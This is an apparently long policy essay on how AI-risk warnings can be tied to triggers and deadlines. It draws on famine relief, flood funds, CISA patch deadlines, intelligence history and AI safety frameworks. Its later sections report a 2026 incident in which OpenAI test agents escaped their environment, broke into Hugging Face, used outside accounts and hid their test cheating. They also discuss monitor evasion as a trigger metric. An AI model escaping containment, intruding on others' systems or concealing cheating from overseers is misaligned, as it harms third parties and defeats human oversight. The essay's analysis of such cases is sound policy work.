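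In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it could proceed safely. A government that agreed would still have had trouble enforcing the ban, because superintelligence does not exist yet and inspectors could not search for it.

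Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence by limiting things an inspector can count. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI.

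The treaty's limit is far below Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A new model trained with that much computation would need no tests under Anthropic's framework, but the treaty would make it illegal. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms get more out of the same computation every year. To slow these algorithmic improvements, they would also restrict some research, which is harder to police than chips because a new algorithm can fit on a laptop.

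A trade ministry could act on the draft without waiting for a treaty by finding out where its country's AI chips are. Diplomats could use it as a starting text for negotiations. But no government could get much of the benefit alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They also list the downsides, including useful AI that nobody would build and the loss of America's lead, and they accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

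The 2025 statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed or the public was ready. The draft agreement puts an executive council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. Those two governments would therefore have great influence over when to end a halt that might last decades.

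## Setting a trigger and a deadline

Most AI warnings don't specify when anyone should act. A minister can accept that a danger is real, that dealing with it is the ministry's job and that a particular measure would help, and still put the measure off. A warner can try to prevent this by proposing a deadline for the measure. If nobody can predict when the danger will arise, the warner can instead propose a trigger, which is an observable condition, agreed in advance, that starts a stated action whenever it occurs.

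### Why people wait

Early action costs money whether or not the disaster happens, and next month's forecast will be better than this month's, so decision-makers are inclined to wait. Suppose a drought has a 30% chance of causing $100 million of losses. In January, an aid donor could spend $10 million on fodder and wells, which would avert 80% of those losses. By July the donor will know whether the drought is serious, but the same spending will avert only 20%. Acting in January yields an average net gain of $14 million, while waiting until July and acting only if necessary yields $3 million. But there is a 70% chance that the January spending will prove unnecessary, and someone will then have to justify it to an auditor. The donor also decides one month at a time rather than choosing between January and July, and waiting another month for a better forecast always seems reasonable.

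Donors waited like this before the Somali famine of 2011. In August 2010 the US government-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) forecast poor rains, according to the Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011). FEWS NET and a United Nations unit kept warning for 11 months, and in March 2011 they warned specifically of famine, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012). The UN declared a famine on July 20. Most of the large donations came after that. An African Union conference on August 25, a year after the first forecast, raised pledges of about $350 million. About 258,000 people died. About 120,000 of them died before the declaration, according to Global Issues' *Another Somalian Famine* (2017).

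The donors' trigger was in effect the famine declaration itself, which came late because of how famine is defined. The UN declares a famine when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, more than 30% of children are acutely malnourished and more than two people in every 10,000 die each day. In a region of a million people, more than 200 must be dying each day before the UN can declare a famine. Evaluators for DFAT, the Australian foreign ministry, later asked whether Australia should have made its major commitments earlier.

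Earlier money would not have saved all of the 120,000. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, mainly blame the war for turning a food crisis into a famine. The armed group al-Shabaab had shut many aid agencies out of the south, and agencies feared prosecution under American counter-terrorism law if the group took their food. The US government eased those rules only in August 2011. But the war doesn't explain the whole delay. The same drought caused an emergency across the Horn of Africa, and Chatham House, a London think tank, found that donors and agencies ignored early warnings there too.

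*A dangerous delay*, a briefing on that drought, urged agencies to act on early warnings without waiting for certainty. They did so in the 2017–18 drought, when donors adopted a "no regret" policy, increased aid before any declaration and let field offices make quick decisions. Refugees International's *We Were Warned* credits this with saving many lives, but says donors had forgotten the lesson by the next drought.

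### Paying before the flood

Some aid agencies now set down in writing, before a disaster threatens, when they will release money, so that the decision doesn't depend on who remembers the last disaster. They call this anticipatory action. Planners choose something forecasters can measure, such as the flow of a river, and set a threshold after checking how often past floods followed similar forecasts. A fund reserves the money, and each agency agrees what it will do with its share. When a forecast crosses the threshold, the fund releases the money without another meeting to decide whether the danger is real.

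The UN had a plan of this kind for the Jamuna river in Bangladesh in 2020, with two thresholds. The first was a forecast that the river was more than 50% likely to reach a level seen about once in five years. When that forecast came on July 4, agencies began checking their lists of recipients and preparing supplies. The second was a five-day forecast from the national flood centre that the water would rise a set height above the official danger level. That forecast came on July 11, and the UN's emergency fund released about $5.2 million. One agency handed out animal feed and watertight drums, and another gave out hygiene kits. The World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka, about $53, to each of 23,434 households by mobile phone.

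Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, compared households that got the cash with similar households nearby that did not. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer possessions and had borrowed less at high interest. The payments were not randomized, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. The main comparison was also between cash and no cash, so some of the benefit would presumably have come from $53 at any time. Households that received the money earlier seemed to do slightly better, but payment dates differed by only a few days.

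The case is better evidence that the procedure works. The fund paid out on a forecast, while people still had time to buy food or move cattle. It accepted in advance that it would sometimes pay for a flood that didn't come.

### A due date for each flaw

The US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities shows how a trigger and a deadline can work together. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept this list of software flaws since November 2021. CISA adds a flaw if it has an official identification number, there is reliable evidence that attackers are using it, and there is a clear action users can take. Each entry gives a required action, usually to install the maker's fix or stop using the product, and a due date by which civilian federal agencies must have done it.

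The original order gave agencies two weeks to fix recent flaws and six months to fix older ones, and let CISA shorten the time in an emergency. When attackers began exploiting a flaw in Log4j, code used in thousands of programs, CISA listed the flaw on December 10, 2021, with a deadline of December 24. In July 2025 it gave agencies one day to fix a flaw in Citrix's remote-access equipment. Each entry gives a due date, so officials don't have to guess how soon "urgent" means.

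Bitsight, a company that scans other organisations' systems from outside, found in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. The due dates may not explain this difference. CISA lists a flaw because criminals are already using it, so owners had more reason to hurry even without the list. Every listed flaw also has a known remedy, and most get plenty of publicity. Most of the organisations in the study were private firms, which the due dates do not bind.

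CISA's own 2023 comparison showed a much smaller gap. Listed flaws were fixed nine days sooner on average than others, and 36 days sooner on systems that face the internet. Bitsight's finding that federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet the deadlines is more directly relevant. Since everyone could read the same list, the agencies' legal duty probably explains part of the difference, though they may also have had better tools or more help from CISA.

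Like the famine declaration, the trigger has the weakness that it activates only after someone has been harmed. It comes too late for the first organisation that attackers break into, but in time for the thousands they have not reached yet. That is tolerable for a flaw in an office server, but such a trigger would be a poor design for a hazard whose first occurrence might be a catastrophe.

### If-then commitments

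AI developers have tried to set triggers that come before the harm. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the example of a model that could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. If a developer's model reaches that point, the developer must make sure that ordinary users cannot get such help from it. Someone who thinks this is decades away can sign as readily as someone who expects it next year. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, notes that sixteen companies made commitments on frontier safety at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and warns that such promises rely on accurate tests of what models can do.

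Companies publish these triggers in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards.

| Developer | Example of a threshold | Promised response | A notable revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Safeguards before release, and during development at a higher "Critical" level | April 2025: stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger |
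| Google DeepMind | The model could substantially help a low-skilled attacker cause mass casualties | Tighter security and an approved safety case before release | September 2025: added harmful manipulation |
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make such weapons | Stronger protection against theft and misuse | February 2026: dropped its promise to halt training if safeguards fell short |

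Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" leave much to the judgment of whoever runs the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to make them measurable. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how many in each group succeed. This comes closer than a written exam to measuring whether the model would help someone carry out a real attack, but it takes far longer.

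Written exams also become less useful as triggers when scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and a company that had promised to stop at 95% would never have had to stop.

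The larger difficulty is that the developer sets the threshold, runs the test and can rewrite the promise. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* announced stronger requirements and clearer guidance, but the same revision let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a similar reason for his company's change in 2026, telling *Time* that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors went ahead.

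Some revision is necessary, because nobody knew in 2023 which capabilities would matter. Adding manipulation to the list, for example, makes a framework stricter. A revision is suspicious when it loosens a threshold just as a model approaches it. Companies could remove most of that suspicion by applying a looser rule only to models whose training begins after the change.

### An agreement by the end of 2026

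In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree internationally on red lines, meaning AI uses or behaviours that are banned everywhere, and to make them operational and enforceable by the end of 2026. Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the call at the UN General Assembly.

Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026. They are very unlikely to reach one before New Year, because the American president opposes even a slowdown. The deadline is still useful because on January 1 anyone will be able to say whether the request failed, which they couldn't do if it had called for red lines "as soon as possible".

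But the deadline applied to "governments" as a group, so no single government would be responsible for missing it. By contrast, a federal agency that leaves a listed flaw unfixed past the due date has broken an order that names the agency. The signatories also set only a final date, 15 months away, and no earlier tasks for particular officials. They could have asked for a chair by January, a list of candidate red lines by April and a first draft by July. If no government had offered a chair by January, they would have had 11 months left to try something else.

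### A limit measured in perplexity

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a trigger for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, following *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

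Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. As the model reads a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Researchers also call this figure pretraining loss, after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Lower is better, and at about 0.69 the model is on average as unsure of each token as someone calling a coin toss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring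 AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

That is a real if-then structure, and the milestone is more definite than "when it is safe". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026) calls their essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. That is harsh on a proposal that was a few hours old, but the proposal does not yet set a limit that a company could violate.

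Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but finds three faults with using loss as a limit. The first is that loss misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, when the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. He uses OpenAI's models as his example. The scores here, reported in Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

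| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

The second fault is that companies could game the measure. They could change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without making the model any weaker, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's essay. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be brilliant and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on the first stage would push companies to do more of the second,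 which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) adds that a company held at the limit could spend the time finding better ways to train, a point Anthropic also made.

A cap could at most halve the speed of progress if the leading companies' models behave like the 19 open-weight models Ivanov examined. Among those with equal perplexity, capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models were improving. Ivanov doubts that the leading companies' models would behave the same way, because companies under a cap would put all their effort into whatever it left unrestricted. OpenAI's record supports this doubt. Between GPT-4o and o3, which came out less than a year apart, the capability score rose 22 points with almost no change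 in loss.

Measuring perplexity per token also makes models hard to compare. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. If a passage has a total surprise of 130 for two models, and one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 170, the first averages 1.0 per token and the second 0.76. An auditor could fix this by measuring surprise per character, as Ivanov in effect did, on a text that none of the companies had seen.

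### Writing a trigger that works

Even if Kaplan's objections hold, loss has the advantage that a company knows it before the second stage of training begins, while it can score the finished model's capabilities only after training ends. Kaplan describes loss as indicating a model's minimum abilities but not its maximum. A very low loss is therefore a good reason to stop, but a high loss does not show that it is safe to continue.

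So it makes sense to use several measures and act when any one of them crosses its threshold. Kaplan would add the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with auditors inside each company checking the figures. A company might find ways to lower any one of these, but it would have trouble lowering all of them while still selling a useful product. Using several measures also produces more false alarms, which the Jamuna plan suggests handling by making the first response cheap and saving the expensive one for stronger evidence.

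The OpenAI proposal might then become a rule an executive could follow, as in this example with invented numbers. If a model's loss on the auditor's text falls below 0.75, its capability score passes 170, or it evades the standard monitor in more than 1% of trials, the chief scientist stops training that day and tells the auditor. The auditor has 14 days to run a fixed set of tests. If the model fails any of them, training stays off until it passes, and the company publishes the date training stopped. People could dispute each number, but the chief scientist would know on any given day whether to stop training.

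The hardest number to choose is the distance between the trigger and the danger. Just as a donor needs the forecast before the cattle die, a developer needs the alert early enough to build safeguards before the model gains the dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's framework therefore sets alert thresholds below the critical ones. According to the trend Ivanov cites, the best models have been gaining about 16.6 points a year on the public version of the capability index. If safeguards take three months to build, the alert threshold has to be about four points below the critical one. If the company tests only every six months, the alert threshold has to be another eight points lower, because a model could cross it the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one.

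That makes a margin of about 12 points, assuming steady progress. But the score jumped by more than 15 points between GPT-4o and o1. If a developer had found that GPT-4o scored just below the alert line and waited for the next finished model to test again, o1 would already have been past the danger threshold, with three months of safeguard work still to do. The developer would have needed to test every few weeks during reinforcement learning.

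## Evidence, credibility and willingness to listen

A chief scientist who has promised to stop training when a model fails a test can still decide that the test was faulty. Every trigger depends on someone believing the warning, and that person often has reasons to hope it is wrong. Intelligence services have long faced this problem because they warn busy, powerful people who already have plans.

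### Specific warnings and receptive leaders

Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, compares surprise attacks that succeeded with attacks that intelligence helped to stop. In *Interview with Assoc. Prof. Erik J. Dahl* (2024), he says that investigators find earlier warnings after almost every major failure, but that these are usually strategic, meaning broad and long-term. Preventing an attack requires tactical warning, which is precise about what is coming. It also requires receptivity, a leader's willingness to take a warning and its source seriously. Dahl thinks most unreceptive leaders don't understand the warning or don't trust the people who bring it.

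The Battle of Midway is an example of a successful warning. *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* (National WWII Museum) recounts that in spring 1942, Joseph Rochefort's codebreakers in Hawaii concluded that Japan was about to attack Midway Island. Navy analysts in Washington disagreed. Rochefort's team had the island send an unencrypted radio report that its water plant had broken down, and soon decoded a Japanese message saying that the target was short of water. *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford, 2020) quotes the argument for preparing. If no attack came, "we may look silly", but the ships could refuel and return to their stations. If an attack found them unready, it would be another Pearl Harbor. Admiral Chester Nimitz accepted this cost-loss reasoning and recalled his carriers, and the American fleet sank four Japanese carriers.

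On August 6, 2001, the CIA gave President George W. Bush a briefing headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It mentioned suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings but gave no date, airport or suspect. It also noted that the FBI had about 70 investigations under way, so a reader could reasonably conclude that somebody was already dealing with the threat. The 9/11 Commission counted it as the 36th item about Bin Laden or al-Qaeda in the president's daily brief that year. The commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers discussed an attack inside the United States again before September 11.

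By comparison, a December 1998 briefing to President Bill Clinton described a plot to hijack an aircraft and trade the passengers for named prisoners. Officials met the same day and agreed to put New York's airports on maximum security. The hijacking never happened, and two briefings to two presidents don't prove much, but the more specific warning got a quick and fairly cheap response.

Dahl's two conditions don't matter equally in every case. According to Sculerati's review of *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl mainly blames unreceptive commanders for Pearl Harbor, but puts much of the blame for 9/11 on a lack of specific intelligence. Sculerati suspects this difference is partly due to who received the intelligence. Military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information from a source they trust, while police officers have to build a case for court and tend to discard anything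 ambiguous. Dahl studied no terrorist attacks on military targets, which might have shown whether the recipient or the type of attack explains the difference. An AI regulator who expects a company to sue is probably more like the police officer, and will want firmer evidence than the company's own engineers would need.

### Doubts about blaming the listener

A leader's receptivity can help explain why a warning was acted on if there was evidence of it beforehand, such as a record of acting on the same source. If the only evidence is that the leader acted on the warning, calling the leader receptive explains nothing. Nimitz's receptivity was visible before Midway, because he had relied on Rochefort's team before the Battle of the Coral Sea a month earlier.

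In *Warning about war*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto challenge the habit of blaming unreceptive leaders. They examined warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and how three governments and three international organisations received them. In their account, whether a warning persuades depends on the kind of conflict, the politics of the moment and the relationship between the source and the recipient. A warner can study many of these factors in advance.

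The best-known warning about Rwanda shows why it is hard to assign blame. In January 1994 the UN's commander there, Roméo Dallaire, cabled New York that an informant had been ordered to register Tutsi in the capital and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire planned to seize hidden weapons within 36 hours. The warning had a source, a hazard, an action and a time, but UN headquarters still refused him permission. His superiors had some reason to hesitate, because Dallaire had also written that he could not rule out a trap, and they remembered the deaths of peacekeepers in Somalia the year before.

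Hindsight makes past warnings look clearer than they were. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) had people read about an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas and estimate how likely each possible outcome had been. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely and judged the facts pointing to it more relevant. Kristian Gleditsch, a conflict researcher, complains in his endorsement of *Warning about War* that people who criticise politicians for ignoring warnings pay little attention to this bias.

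Others think Dahl's first condition sets too high a standard for analysts. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* argues that intelligence assesses probabilities and is not designed to predict specific events. AI researchers are in a similar position, since nobody can give the date on which a company will lose control of a model. Proctor avoids the problem by distinguishing warnings by the decision they serve. An exploratory warning informs strategy and budgets, while a dynamic one informs action during a crisis. A broad AI warning may therefore be good enough for a ministry deciding whether to hire model testers, but useless to an executive deciding whether to stop a training run immediately. Jack Davis, a longtime CIA analyst, wanted the rest of government to share responsibility for strategic warning with the intelligence agencies.

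### When false alarms cost trust

A leader may also stop listening because earlier warnings were false alarms. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so tornadoes are a good test of whether repeated false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, other things being equal. This is stronger evidence than most research on warnings offers, because it counts casualties instead of intentions. If forecasters warned less often to reduce false alarms, they would miss more tornadoes, and Simmons and Sutter calculate that the two effects on casualties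 would roughly cancel out.

Survey results conflict on what explains the casualty figures. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although they did not know how accurate their local warnings were. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reported a survey of 4,162 people in the Southeast that found no link between a county's false-alarm ratio and what its residents did. People there believed the warnings were more accurate than they were.

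The effect also seems weak for hurricanes. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, surveyed South Carolinians after two storms in 1996 had threatened their coast and then struck North Carolina. The earlier false alarm made little difference to whether they left for the second storm. Coastal residents can watch on television as a hurricane turns away, so they know why the warning failed. Mileti and Sorensen argued in 1990 that false alarms do little damage if people understand the reason for them.

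In laboratory experiments, stating a probability helped preserve trust in forecasts. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions*, had participants play road managers who decided each night whether to pay to salt the roads. As the forecasts became less accurate, participants who saw only a predicted temperature grew reluctant to act. Those who also saw the chance of freezing were less affected, trusted the forecast more and made better decisions. In a later experiment, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) found that a large increase in false alarms reduced compliance, but a slight decrease made no significant difference.

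People who warn about AI risks could easily give probabilities too. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of any. Sceptics still cite this as a false alarm. If OpenAI had announced a 10% chance of serious misuse, the absence of serious misuse would have been the outcome it expected. A company that repeatedly gives probabilities also builds a record that outsiders can score for accuracy. The tornado results apply only loosely to AI, though, because one weather office issues dozens of warnings a year, while AI warnings come from many rival sources and concern events that have mostly never happened.

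### Warnings from companies that sell the product

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, accuses Anthropic of frightening the government into rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which economists call regulatory capture. *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by technology adviser Eric Miller, sets out the charge in detail. Miller argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up could not staff a complicated compliance programme. He also argues that restrictions on freely downloadable models would push customers towards paid services such as Anthropic's. Other critics think the warnings are advertising, since a model that could bring down a bank must be good at programming.

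Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. The company's June framework supports him on start-ups, because it exempts small developers. It supports him less on open models, because a small firm that builds its product on a large developer's free model would still suffer if the government blocked that model's release.

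In the same dispute, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and making business harder for the whole industry. If he is right, the advertising charge is less plausible, because hostile customers and delayed data centres hurt a company's business. A company could still accept those losses if it expected to gain more from the rules.

In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), who signed the July statement by AI employees, vouches for the signatories he knows. They may well be sincere, but people can sincerely believe things that suit their employer, so sincerity doesn't settle whether to believe them.

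A reader can instead ask how often the company would issue the same warning if it were false. In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 models are dangerous. If the company warns about 80% of its models whether or not they are dangerous, because warnings attract attention, it issues eight correct warnings and 792 false ones. The chance that a model it warns about is dangerous is then 1%, the same as before the warning. If the company still warns about 80% of dangerous models but only 1% of harmless ones, because each warning reduces its sales, the chance rises to about 45%.

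Courts use similar reasoning when they admit a second-hand statement that badly damaged the person who made it, on the theory that people seldom invent such things. By this standard, a company that is raising money gives weak evidence when it says "our next model could be dangerous" and much stronger evidence when it says "our model attacked somebody, and we noticed late." A speaker who resigns also gives something up. Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

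### The disclosure of July 21

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in one of its internal tests had escaped their test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. A week later it added that the models had also used accounts on four other outside services. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had directed them to attack anyone. Researchers had asserted for years that AI agents might do something like this. Axios wrote that a decade of warnings about AI safety had never produced such a reckoning in the industry.

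OpenAI's admission went against its interest, though perhaps less than it first appears. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on July 16 and was already investigating, so the truth might have come out anyway. OpenAI's post also invited security teams to apply for access to its models. Klonick (2026) concluded in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. But the evidence for the break-in did not depend on OpenAI's word, because Hugging Face had found it first.

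The clearest decisions came from OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *As the AI industry calls for help to “pace” AI development*, reports that Altman said on a podcast, "we paused training". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a narrower pause. The company immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them case by case. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

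OpenAI gave the incident as one reason for these changed decisions. The other was early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI reached that judgement on August 7, after Altman had spoken of a pause, so the incident probably caused the first stop and Astra helped prolong the caution. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Astra had no part in the attack, so the model's delay is weaker evidence of what the incident changed.

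OpenAI also permanently deactivated the research prototype involved. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, warned that this might give people false reassurance, because the cheating came more from training methods than from one model. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said there was no assurance that either OpenAI or Anthropic would give itself enough time before moving on.

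Politicians in Washington mostly talked rather than acted. Two days after the disclosure, lawmakers proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Mitchell's *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (2026) reports that on July 29 President Trump said "We're looking at controls" and added in the same answer that they must not put the country second to China. By mid-September he was calling the warnings exaggerated.

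Representative Suhas Subramanyam hoped to amend the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, to include explicit rules on containing models, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill already counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents it covers, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. On September 17, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

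Senator Josh Hawley opened his investigation on September 10, the same day Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information for assessing its models. An OpenAI spokesman pointed to the report the company had already published. ABC News thought the senators were also responding to Coxon's resignation two days earlier, so the inquiry can't be attributed to the incident alone. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Altman declined to testify at Hawley's hearing on September 30. Hawley argued there that developers should pay for damage their systems cause, but other senators worried that a slowdown would help China. On the scale used for Mill Street, these responses count only as putting the issue on the agenda.

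The day before the hearing, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, asking a California court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit meritless. If the court grants the order, OpenAI will have to obey it whether or not anyone there is willing to listen.

### The warning OpenAI missed

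OpenAI had received a better warning before any of this. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that in late May an internal team had seen agents communicating without authorisation and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know the significance of this, and the tests resumed. Dahl's distinction does not fit this case well, because the evidence was specific and the leaders may have been willing to listen, but nobody had presented it to them as a warning.

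OpenAI's remedy depends less on whether people are willing to listen. When its monitoring system raises an alert of the highest priority, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The drawbacks are more false alarms and a higher computing cost, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

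The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But it had improved the monitors used in its investigation using what it knew about the models' actions, so that estimate may partly reflect hindsight. A fairer test would use an incident the monitors' designers had never seen.

### What outsiders can check

An outside investigator can find things a company overlooked or would have described differently. OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour, and they published a report on August 26, the same day as the company's. OpenAI's first account had presented the models as fixated on a narrow testing goal. At the Senate hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, described the Hugging Face attack as "just an offshoot" of something more ambitious. About 700 of some 10,000 agents had taken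 part, and agents had spent days trying to hide that they were cheating on their tests. A regulator who had read only the first account might have fixed the test without addressing the concealment. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, found matters that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed after both reports came out.

Outsiders can also show that all or part of a claim is exaggerated. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, some critics called it hype. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), though it could only use what others had made public. It found that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This is more useful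 than a verdict of "true" or "hype" because a software company could conclude that it should install fixes for known flaws faster, without assuming that attackers would suddenly discover many more.

Evaluators embedded in a company see more than those outside it. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

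Evaluators who work inside a company could also find its leaders more receptive. Dahl recommends that intelligence officers and the people they advise work together regularly, so that they trust one another before a crisis. A chief scientist who would ignore a stranger's letter may listen to an evaluator they already know. But familiarity could also make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass the company, as could depending on it for access.

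The limits on publication matter most when a decision is near. If a company asks for a month's delay on a report about a model it will release in two weeks, customers will learn of the danger after they have started using the model. A redaction may protect a trade secret or remove the one test result that would have changed a reader's mind, and readers can't tell which. The agreements could deal with much of this by letting evaluators state in every report whether the redactions affected their conclusions, and by ruling out any delay past the release date.

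## Open letters: many signatures or a specific request

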